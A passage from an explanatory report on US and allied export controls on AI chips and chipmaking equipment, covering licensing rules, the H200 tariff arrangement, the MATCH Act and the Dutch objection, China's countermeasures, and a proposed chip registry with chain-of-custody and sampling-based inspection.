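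Some Trump administration officials feared that a loophole could have let Chinese firms such as Alibaba legally buy servers with Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in most countries outside China (Stanciuc, 2026). On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance stating that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified existing rules.

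If BIS is right, any such sale without a licence was a violation. But Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the way the government withdrew the Diffusion Rule. A clear answer in May 2025 would have helped exporters. For a year, companies that read the rules cautiously may have lost orders to less cautious competitors.

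Meanwhile, officials considered returning to worldwide licensing. Under a draft plan of March 2026, foreign buyers everywhere would have needed the Commerce Department's approval for AI chips, with closer scrutiny of larger orders, according to Digital Watch's *AI chips exports face tighter US oversight under new proposal*. A department spokesperson denied that this would revive the Diffusion Rule, which the department called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Like that rule, the draft required approval worldwide and treated small orders more lightly. The main difference was that the draft sorted buyers by order size, while the Diffusion Rule sorted them first by country.

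### The five-country rule

The rule of 19 November 2026 was much narrower than the March draft. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required licences for any buyer in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and a number of Gulf and Central Asian states, and the rule added five more countries. BIS published the rule under its own name, but stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The Treasury is not one of the four departments that review individual licences.

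BIS can add more countries to the five. It also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse position in the American control system. EconoTimes reported that Singapore's ministries were discussing the rule's scope with US officials and looking for ways to keep chips available to legitimate companies. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required its own permits for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. If the company in the example later wanted to sell its H200s to a buyer in Thailand, it would need permission from both the American and Malaysian governments.

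The table shows how the order for 1,000 H200s would have fared under each set of rules.

| Rules | Malaysian parent | American parent | Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2025 | No licence | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial |
| AI Diffusion Rule as written | No licence for an order of this size | No licence for an order of this size | Licence, presumption of denial |
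| May 2025 to November 2026 | No licence | No licence | Licence, but exporters were unsure of this until 31 May 2026 |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Licence, case by case | No licence if the exporter reports the sale | Licence, presumption of denial |

The present rule is stricter for this order than the Diffusion Rule would have been, but looser for a company in Portugal or India, because BIS no longer caps what those countries can buy. Carnegie warned in May 2025 that if Washington put controls on Malaysia and Thailand, smugglers would move elsewhere, perhaps to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. BIS has now put Brazil on its list, which fits the warning, although BIS could also have acted as a precaution. A list of risky countries leaves most trade unrestricted, but officials usually add a country only after seeing signs of trouble there.

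### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

Sales to China itself have depended more on negotiation. The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20. In July the US government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, although the chip had not changed. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

The Chinese government then discouraged the purchases. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including ways to track the chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features. Officials also urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

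On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The government would take 25% this time. Five weeks later, BIS published the rule that put the decision into effect.

The government collects its share through an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips shipped to China from the United States, where the laboratory tests must take place. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, and the importer pays a 25% tariff, which would be $6,250 on a $25,000 chip. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export policy (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

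A direct charge would have been hard to defend because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing a licence. Charging for the chip when it enters the US means the payment is formally neither an export tax nor a licence fee. Critics argue that the arrangement still breaks the Act's ban on fees, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. Their objection is understandable, since an exporter who wants the licence cannot avoid the payment.

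Other terms protect American buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to certify that a sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. Total exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received since its launch. If American customers had received a million H200s, exporters could ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap rises as Americans buy more, so it does not set a fixed limit on China's computing power.

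BIS expected the change to bring only about 100 more applications a year. Each could cover a very large order, so the number of licences is a poor measure of how much computing power China receives.

An American licence does not oblige the buyer's government to allow the purchase, and China again made its own decision on the H200. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had told Chinese shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country. Two weeks later Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies.

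### Licences as bargaining chips

A country that controls something others need can reasonably ask for better behaviour in return. Under the Diffusion Rule, governments that signed agreements could receive larger quotas. The Carnegie Endowment argued that Washington should press Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies in exchange for American chips. Such a concession serves the same purpose as the export control because it makes the chips less likely to help China.

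The 25% share does not do this, because paying the tariff does not make an H200 any slower. If Nvidia passes on the cost, Chinese companies may buy somewhat fewer chips, but a lower cap would reduce sales more reliably. The payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its security officials might prefer to refuse. The laboratory tests, the customer checks and the ban on military users are better evidence that security still matters in these decisions, and BIS could have kept all of them without taking a share.

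Washington's 15% share of H20 revenue also depended on Beijing, because Chinese officials could reduce sales by telling companies not to buy the chip. They had reason to, since Washington had blocked the chip in April and released it in July, which made it risky to build a data centre around. Uncertain supply also makes Huawei's chips more attractive, even where they are slower.

Bargaining also takes time. The Biden administration took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, while both sides waited for licences. Carnegie doubted that the Commerce and State Departments could conduct dozens of such negotiations at once. It expected either poor bargains or a backlog that would unintentionally stop exports.

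Washington has also suspended whole rules in trade negotiations. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions on listed companies to firms in which they own at least half. It suspended the change in November as part of a trade truce with China, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The separate rule on Chinese parents still covers AI chips during this period, so the suspension matters more for other goods. Even so, exporters can see that a control may depend on talks about unrelated matters.

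### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS can make such changes quickly because the Export Control Reform Act lets it issue rules without prior notice or public comment. Some members of Congress want to write part of the policy into law. The AI Overwatch Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, would block sales of Blackwell-calibre chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). An earlier version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would also have let Congress review and block individual chip exports, much as it can with arms sales.

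The Blackwell ban would change little at first. The B200 is well above the limits for case-by-case review, so applications to sell it to China already face a presumption of denial. A president can reverse that presumption with a new rule, as happened with the H200, but the ban would bind the administration until it expired or Congress changed it. As described, the ban would not stop sales of the H200, which belongs to the generation before Blackwell.

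The Act is one of three export-control bills that the House has put into the annual defence authorisation bill. The others are the Chip Security Act, which covers checks on where chips are after delivery, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Lawmakers often attach measures to this bill because Congress passes it every year, but the final version may not include them. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, and Congress left it out of the final bill.

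The House had passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The final House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. The week before, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to let the three bills be included. Shortly afterwards, he led a hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about diversion to China. On 9 December The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Both chambers still had to approve the final text and the President had to sign it, so none of the three bills was law at that point.

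## Controls on chipmaking machines and on goods made abroad

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, and ASML assembles its lithography machines in the Netherlands. These chips and machines can reach a third country without entering the United States. American law often still applies to them because they contain American parts or were made with American technology.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

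The foreign direct product rule covers certain goods made abroad directly from American technology or software. It also covers them if the factory, or an essential machine in it, is a product of American technology. For example, the rule could apply to an H200 that TSMC finishes in Taiwan and a distributor wants to ship directly to Malaysia.

1. The distributor checks whether the rule lists this kind of product. It does, because the H200 is a 3A090.a chip.
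2. The distributor then considers how TSMC made it. TSMC uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and one essential American machine would be enough.
3. The rule may apply only to some destinations. For AI chips it applies worldwide. BIS extended it in January 2025 and, as Morrison Foerster points out, kept the extension in November 2026 while rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
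4. US export law therefore treats the chip much as if Nvidia had made it in Texas. The distributor needs a licence for Malaysia but generally would not for Germany.

The rule dates from 1959. It became much more important in 2020, when BIS wrote a version that stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. BIS added versions for AI chips and supercomputers in October 2022 and one for chipmaking machines in December 2024.

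### How it reaches a machine made in the Netherlands

Under an older test, a foreign product comes under US export law if controlled American parts and software make up more than a set share of its value. This *de minimis* share is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few, such as Iran.

Only American parts that would need a licence on their own count toward the share. Suppose a Dutch machine sells for $60 million and contains $18 million of American parts, of which $12 million would need a licence for China. The share is 20%, so the machine is outside US law. If BIS later adds the other $6 million of parts to its list, the share rises to 30% and the machine needs an American licence.

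BIS can also lower the share to zero. In October 2023 it did this for lithography machines with an overlay (alignment error) between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, if they were going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. A single controlled American part was then enough to bring such a machine under US export rules. BIS exempted machines that the exporting country already had on its own control list.

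The 2024 version of the foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover a machine just for containing a chip made with American technology. Almost every chip factory has American equipment, so almost every modern chipmaking machine contains such a chip. But BIS exempted machines exported from more than thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, so the rule mainly affects factories in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and South Korea.

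These controls are also hard to enforce abroad. American officials cannot search a Dutch warehouse without Dutch help, so they rely on the threat of penalties. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. These would be disastrous for ASML or TSMC but matter much less to a Chinese toolmaker that the United States has already cut off.

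A foreign company can also try to avoid the controls by replacing its American suppliers. Under the *de minimis* test, it only has to reduce the American content of its products below the threshold. The foreign direct product rule is harder to avoid, because the company would have to replace its factory's machines and design software, and perhaps the chips in its products.

### What a foundry must find out about its customers

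The 2020 rule barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, but TSMC could comply only if it knew which orders were for Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor that TSMC had made. The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials believed TSMC had made more than two million of these processors. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, uses two of them, so they could have supplied up to a million 910Cs. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If both figures are about right, Huawei obtained the equivalent of several years of its domestic output through one disguised customer.

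BIS responded in January 2025 by presuming that advanced logic chips are restricted. A foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) must overcome this presumption before treating an unapproved designer's chip as unrestricted. The limit of 30 billion transistors would have helped in this case because TSMC could have measured the die itself, even if Sophgo misstated the chip's purpose. On TSMC's 7-nanometre process, any die larger than about 330 square millimetres exceeds the limit, and the Ascend's die is well above that size.

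The foundry could also rely on a transistor count from a BIS-approved packaging company. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported that chip companies used this as a fast track for designers in third countries, and that the November 2026 rule sharply narrowed it to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies. According to Morrison Foerster, whether a designer can still use such a route depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

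The rule also burdens honest chip designers in the affected countries. A start-up with an ordinary chip may now need BIS's approval before a foundry will take its order. 이 describes concern in South Korea about lost business for Samsung's foundry and for local packaging companies. The rule could therefore help TSMC, whose large customers can get approval more easily, and hurt its rivals.

### Why a machine is different from a chip

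A diverted chipmaking machine can add more computing power than a diverted chip because it can go on producing chips for decades. Suppose an immersion lithography machine, which puts water between the lens and the wafer, exposes 250 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year, or 1.5 million exposures. If each wafer needs 40 of these exposures, the machine can handle the exposures for 37,500 wafers a year. With 60 large processors on each wafer and half of them faulty, that makes about 1.1 million good processors a year. A smuggler would have to carry over a million chips across the border every year to match that output, though the factory would also need many other machines to produce it.

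Chipmaking machines are much harder to hide than chips. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in about 40 freight containers. The manufacturer's engineers install it and usually return to maintain it, so the manufacturer knows where it is.

It is harder to know what a machine is making. American lawmakers worry that Huawei, SMIC and other Chinese firms buy equipment for older factories and later move it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

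Governments can also restrict servicing after machines are sold, including replacement parts, recalibration and software updates. In October 2022 BIS required Americans, regardless of employer, to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese factory. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A year later BIS exempted Americans who worked for companies from allied countries.

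### What the Netherlands and Japan control

The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. In September 2023 it also began to require licences for ASML's most accurate immersion machines and for some deposition equipment. It extended the licence requirement to two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, in September 2024, and to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. The foreign trade minister decides each application.

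BIS had claimed control of the 1970i and 1980i by lowering the *de minimis* share to zero, with an exception for machines on the exporting country's own control list. When the Dutch government listed the two models in 2024, it took back from Washington the power to decide on their export, but it had to adopt a control that Washington wanted.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has required licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection.

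| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | BIS, with Defense, Energy and State | Foreign trade minister | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry |
| Destinations covered | Mainly China and other embargoed countries | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with a simpler procedure for 42 places |
| Unlisted equipment for an advanced Chinese factory | Needs a licence | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |

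The last row shows the most important difference. BIS controls an American machine because of the factory it is going to, even if the machine is not advanced enough to be on its list. The Dutch and Japanese governments rely mainly on their lists, so a Japanese company may be able to supply a Chinese factory that its American competitor cannot.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, argues that these gaps let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older immersion machines and make advanced chips on them with multiple exposures. In 2023 TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a Huawei phone, which shows that the method works, although the extra steps take time and produce more defective chips.

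### Why Wassenaar has not closed the gaps

Governments already coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its 42 members agree on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. The members include Russia but not China. All members must agree before the group adds an item, so Russia has been able, since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, to block controls that most of the others want.

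Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement makes its own licensing decisions, so even a perfect control list would not guarantee that members block the same sales. Members tell each other about some refusals, but none can veto another's sale. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands and others have adopted some new controls in parallel, outside the Arrangement. This avoids Russia's veto over changes to the list, but these countries still differ on licensing and servicing.

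The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) had more power. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc, and later to China, and eventually it had 17 members. A member that wanted to sell a listed good to one of these countries needed the others' consent, so any member could block the sale. The members shared an opponent, and most depended on American military protection. They closed CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

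A veto works only when the exporter describes the goods truthfully. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines with control units from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. The machines were large, but their size did not expose the fraud because the customs papers described them as something else. American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. The sale became public only in 1987, and Congress later banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years.

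### What the MATCH Act would require of allies

Congress is considering a bill that would make allies match American controls without giving them a vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, was introduced in April. It would require American officials to list machines that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in large numbers at a comparable standard, along with the factories in those countries that produce advanced chips.

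Diplomats would then ask each ally that makes such machines to control shipments of listed machines to anywhere in China. They would also ask for controls on shipping any equipment to the listed factories and on servicing equipment there. Factories that foreign companies already own and operate in China would be exempt.

If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would impose the controls itself. The bill would give officials several grounds for jurisdiction, including any controlled American content and any chip made with American technology. They could also restrict American parts that go into the foreign machines. The United States could lift these controls once the ally had adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its controls.

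The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, soon proposed a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Original bill | Baumgartner's substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Sales to listed factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
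| Servicing at listed factories | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Immersion lithography machines | All covered automatically | Officials decide after a review |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

In June, Baumgartner offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) to attach the measure to the defence bill. The amendment kept the 240 days and directed officials to consult allies when drawing up the lists. In the Senate's version, Congress would declare a diplomatic agreement, with incentives for allies, "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". According to ChinaTalk, the two chambers differ mainly in tone.

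Both the original bill and the substitute would change servicing more than sales. The original defines servicing to include remote help, training, software updates and advice on good maintenance, so ASML could not avoid the rule by keeping its engineers in the Netherlands. The substitute no longer requires officials to refuse every application, so they could approve, for example, a repair to prevent an accident.

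### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It prefers to judge each sale separately and to agree on controls voluntarily. Under CoCom, the Netherlands and the United States could veto each other's sales, whereas the MATCH Act would give Washington the final decision on both countries' sales.

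The Netherlands also has a lot of money at stake. China provided nearly €11 billion of ASML's revenue in 2025, or 33% of the €32.7 billion total. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

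The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby in Washington on 9 and 10 December, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego called the proposal too broad and suggested it might have to wait until 2027. But by 9 December, the House had included it in its final version of the defence bill, The Business Times reported.

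Dutch officials have a reasonable complaint about fairness, because the Trump administration lets Nvidia sell the H200 to China while Congress is asking ASML to give up sales of machines that would help China make chips weaker than the H200. But the two policies can be consistent if the aim is to keep China dependent on imported chips. A Chinese company that buys an H200 must return to Nvidia for its next chip, whereas chipmaking machines would let a Chinese factory make its own. Even so, Dutch and Japanese companies would bear much of the loss in revenue under this policy, while Nvidia gains revenue.

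### How much a servicing ban would do

IO+ reports that yields (the share of chips that work) at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. FDD Action expects Huawei's machines to become obsolete within a few years. Both are predictions, and FDD Action is campaigning for the bill.

The nearest precedent suggests otherwise. In October 2022 American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of storage chips. The company struggled to expand, but by early 2025 it was selling some of the most advanced storage chips on the market. However, it could still buy Japanese and European equipment, and it depends less on lithography than a processor factory does. A ban that included ASML and Tokyo Electron would be much harder to withstand.

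The Chinese firms CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough immersion machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. A ban on new sales would therefore take years to limit them, while a servicing ban would affect machines they already have. The stockpiles may also contain spare parts, which would delay the effect of a servicing ban.

### What China has bought and built since 2022

China's total purchases of chipmaking equipment rose despite the controls. SEMI, the industry's trade association, recorded Chinese spending of $28.3 billion in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024, an increase of 75% in two years. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% to 41% over the same period.

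Much of this equipment was for older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly don't cover. Some of the increase was stockpiling. The US imposed its controls in October 2022, but Japan's took effect nine months later and the Netherlands' eleven months later, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile. The MATCH Act could lead to stockpiling on a larger scale. At the 2024 rate, Chinese firms would spend about $33 billion on equipment in the 240 days before the substitute's deadline. The bill would let officials extend the deadline only if they reported what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

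China's output of AI chips has grown from a low base. Kessler estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and Somala and Bye expect it to make 1.5 million in 2026. Comparing these figures may exaggerate the growth, because Kessler was defending the controls and the estimates use different methods. Still, an increase anywhere near that size means the controls have slowed Huawei but not stopped it.

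China has made the least progress in lithography. In 2024 its industry ministry promoted a domestic machine with a resolution of 65 nanometres and an overlay (alignment error) of 8 nanometres, more than three times that of the least accurate immersion machines on the American list. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a better, immersion-type machine from a Shanghai start-up. Three months later Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for that in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely.

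### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

The Dutch government fears that the MATCH Act would help Chinese toolmakers by removing their foreign competitors. This is plausible because a Chinese factory that can buy a Dutch machine has little reason to try an unproven domestic one, and toolmakers improve their machines by watching them run in real factories. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers those customers and deprive Western toolmakers of revenue they would otherwise spend on research.

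Supporters of controls reply that China was already determined to replace foreign machines, and that demand for domestic machines does not mean Chinese firms can build them. CSET's market share data give some support to both sides. Chinese firms gained share in deposition and etching, where they already had workable products, but hardly any in lithography, where foreign controls were strict and customers had the most reason to look for a domestic supplier.

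This suggests that controls are most likely to backfire when the targeted country's firms are close to making a substitute. The MATCH Act partly allows for this by covering only machines that China cannot make in quantity at a comparable standard. It would also try to stop Chinese toolmakers from getting foreign parts, so that they could not build a machine from imported lasers and optics. A control gains little and may create a competitor if China will match the machine in two years, but it could matter through several generations of AI models if China is ten years away. Officials would have to forecast when China will match each type of machine, while Chinese companies try to hide their progress.

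### China's own export controls

China has responded by restricting mineral exports. It produces nearly all the world's newly mined gallium, which is used in some specialised chips, and refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which toolmakers need for magnets, lasers and other parts. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its new controls on machines and memory, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths.

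In October 2025 the Chinese government announced rules that closely resembled the American ones. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence for certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value, or if the products were made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. China would have reviewed applications involving chips of 14 nanometres or finer individually. In November 2025 it suspended the rules for a year as part of the same trade truce in which the United States suspended its restrictions on companies half-owned by listed firms.

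Mineral controls also have weaknesses. A factory uses only small amounts of gallium, traders can send it through third countries, and other producers can open refineries if prices stay high. Building a refinery takes years, though probably fewer than developing an EUV machine. A shortage can stop production within months, before new refineries open, so China does not need a permanent monopoly to make a government reconsider.

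Beijing has objected to the MATCH Act as well. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington warned in July 2026 of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. China also has Blocking Rules, which let it order companies not to comply with foreign laws it considers improper. IO+ notes that a servicing ban could expose ASML to legal action under these rules. ASML could then face US penalties if it services machines in China and Chinese penalties if it refuses.

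## Recording each chip from the factory to the data centre

Licence records cover only single shipments, but a chip registry would track each chip from manufacture to destruction. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) outlines an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers.

No international registry exists. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires the exporter, re-exporter or transferor to report licence-free sales to American-owned companies, and each report covers only one transaction.

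### What an entry would contain

Scher and colleagues propose a simple register in the MIRI draft. Within 120 days, each country would list every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with the location, type, number and connections of its chips and, "where available", their serial numbers. Each country would then update its list at least every 90 days. A fuller register would have an entry for each chip and keep its history. The table shows one possible design.

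| Field | Contents | Who reports | What officials can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unique number and a key for checking it | Chip factory | Test logs |
| Type | Model, TPP and memory | Designer | Design files, laboratory tests |
| Maker | Factory, wafer and packaging plant | Factory and packaging company | Wafer and memory deliveries |
| Owner | Legal owner and ultimate parent | Seller and buyer | Invoices, company accounts |
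| Location | Building, rack and server | Data centre operator | Inspections, electricity use |
| Transfers | Date, sender, carrier and recipient | Sender and recipient | Customs records |
| Repairs | Fault, parts removed and parts fitted | Operator and repairer | Warranty claims |
| Destruction | Date, method and witness | Whoever destroys the chip | Destruction certificate |

### Who reports at each handover

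Take the Malaysian company's order for 1,000 H200s, which would fill 125 servers of eight chips.

1. TSMC makes the processors, packages them with memory and opens an entry for each chip that passes its tests.
2. TSMC ships the chips to a server maker. TSMC reports the departure and the server maker reports the arrival, then links eight chip numbers to each server.
3. The exporter puts the 1,000 numbers on its customs declaration. Malaysian customs officers compare them with the import papers.
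4. The data centre confirms that the chips have arrived and records the rack that holds each one.

This series of confirmations is the chain of custody. It works best if the sender stays responsible until the recipient signs for the shipment. If the exporter ships 125 servers and the data centre confirms 120, officials learn within days that five servers, holding 40 chips, are missing and who had them last. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing unique identifiers and a registry first, then adding chain of custody and random audits.

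The two sides could agree to lie, so customs records and inspections still matter. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of every planned transfer, even within a country, so that inspectors could watch it. The Coalition Technical Body, the international agency in their draft, would have to approve each transfer in advance.

### Counting at the factory

A registry is only as complete as its first entries. A chip that leaves the factory without one will never show up as missing, so inspectors need an independent estimate of how many chips the factory made. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry with the accounting that governments use for nuclear material. For any plant and period, the basic sum is:

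expected stock = opening stock + deliveries and production − shipments − destruction

Inspectors then count the actual stock and investigate any difference.

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 large processors on each. Half fail, which leaves 300,000 for packaging. If each needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, as an H200 does, the packaging company should use 1.8 million stacks. But the memory makers report delivering 1.95 million, and inspectors find 30,000 in the storeroom. That leaves 120,000 stacks unaccounted for, enough for 20,000 unrecorded chips. Some may have broken during assembly, but the company would have to show inspectors the broken stacks.

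A factory could cheat most easily by reporting good processors as faulty. In this example, reporting a failure rate of 51% instead of 50% could hide 6,000 good processors. Inspectors would need to see the electrical test results and watch the rejects being destroyed. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the production of memory as well as processors.

Checking only what leaves the gate would be less intrusive. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors waited outside certain missile factories, where they could weigh vehicles big enough to carry a missile and x-ray some of them. This would be harder at a chip factory, because a worker can carry a tray of processors by hand and, as Scher and colleagues point out, it is difficult to tell what a chip does from the outside. Inspectors with access to the design could identify AI chips much more easily,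 because current ones have unusually large amounts of fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

### Tying an identity to a chip

A serial number printed on a chip is easy to read but also easy to copy onto a cheaper processor. The factory can instead burn the number into fuses in the silicon, so that software can read it but not change it. Even then, a dishonest operator could write a program to report the number of a chip that left the data centre months ago.

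A secret key makes this kind of fraud much harder. During production, the chip receives two mathematically related numbers: a private key, which stays inside it, and a public key, which goes into the registry. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the computer checks the signature against the public key. Because the number is new each time, a fraudster can't reuse a recording of an old answer.

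*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies extraction of the private key as the main danger, because another device can then answer in the chip's place. A correct signature also doesn't show where the chip is, but the time it takes to arrive can put an upper limit on how far away the chip is. Remote location checks are based on this limit.

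### How records and chips come apart

Some gaps in the records arise without fraud. When a start-up goes bankrupt, the liquidator may sell its servers to a buyer who has never heard of the registry. When one company takes over another, the chips stay where they are, but their owner has a new ultimate parent, so different American licence requirements may apply. Registering the sale has to be a condition of legal ownership, as with cars, or the records will become less accurate with each resale.

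Repairs are more frequent than sales. Technicians often replace a whole board rather than look for the faulty part. If the registry lists only the server, eight chips can leave on a "broken" board while the server stays in its rack. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and 3% need repair each year. An operator could declare 100 working chips faulty and hide them among the 3,000 that leave legitimately. The repairer therefore needs to read each chip's number and confirm the fault independently.

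Scher and colleagues would count broken chips as working until the international agency had arranged to certify their destruction. Nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission. This rule would remove the incentive to declare working chips broken, but data centres would have to store and guard a lot of scrap. The 14-day notice would also complicate repairs, since the draft exempts only emergency moves for safety or security. Operators would probably keep registered spares on site.

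The biggest gap in a registry would be the chips that already exist. Millions left the factory unregistered, and officials would have to rely on owners to declare them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a registry would be especially useful against training spread over several sites, because this method is less efficient and so needs more chips. But it warns that developers are getting better at training on a mixture of hardware. A developer could combine old, unregistered chips with new, registered ones and exceed a legal limit without the regulator noticing.

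If the world's computing power doubled every year, the unregistered chips' share of it would fall to an eighth of its original level within three years, even if none of them wore out. But under a treaty with a fixed limit, they would be just as dangerous in the third year as in the first, and more dangerous if training methods had improved.

### How many chips inspectors must check

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small sample. Let *p* be the share of registered chips that are missing. If an inspector picks one entry at random, the chip will be there with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* chips in a random sample will be there with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the inspector finds at least one gap with probability:

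1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding a gap, *n* has to be about 3 divided by *p*. The table applies this to a registry of 20 million chips.

| Share missing | Chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | About 30,000 |
| 0.000085% | 17 | About 3.2 million |

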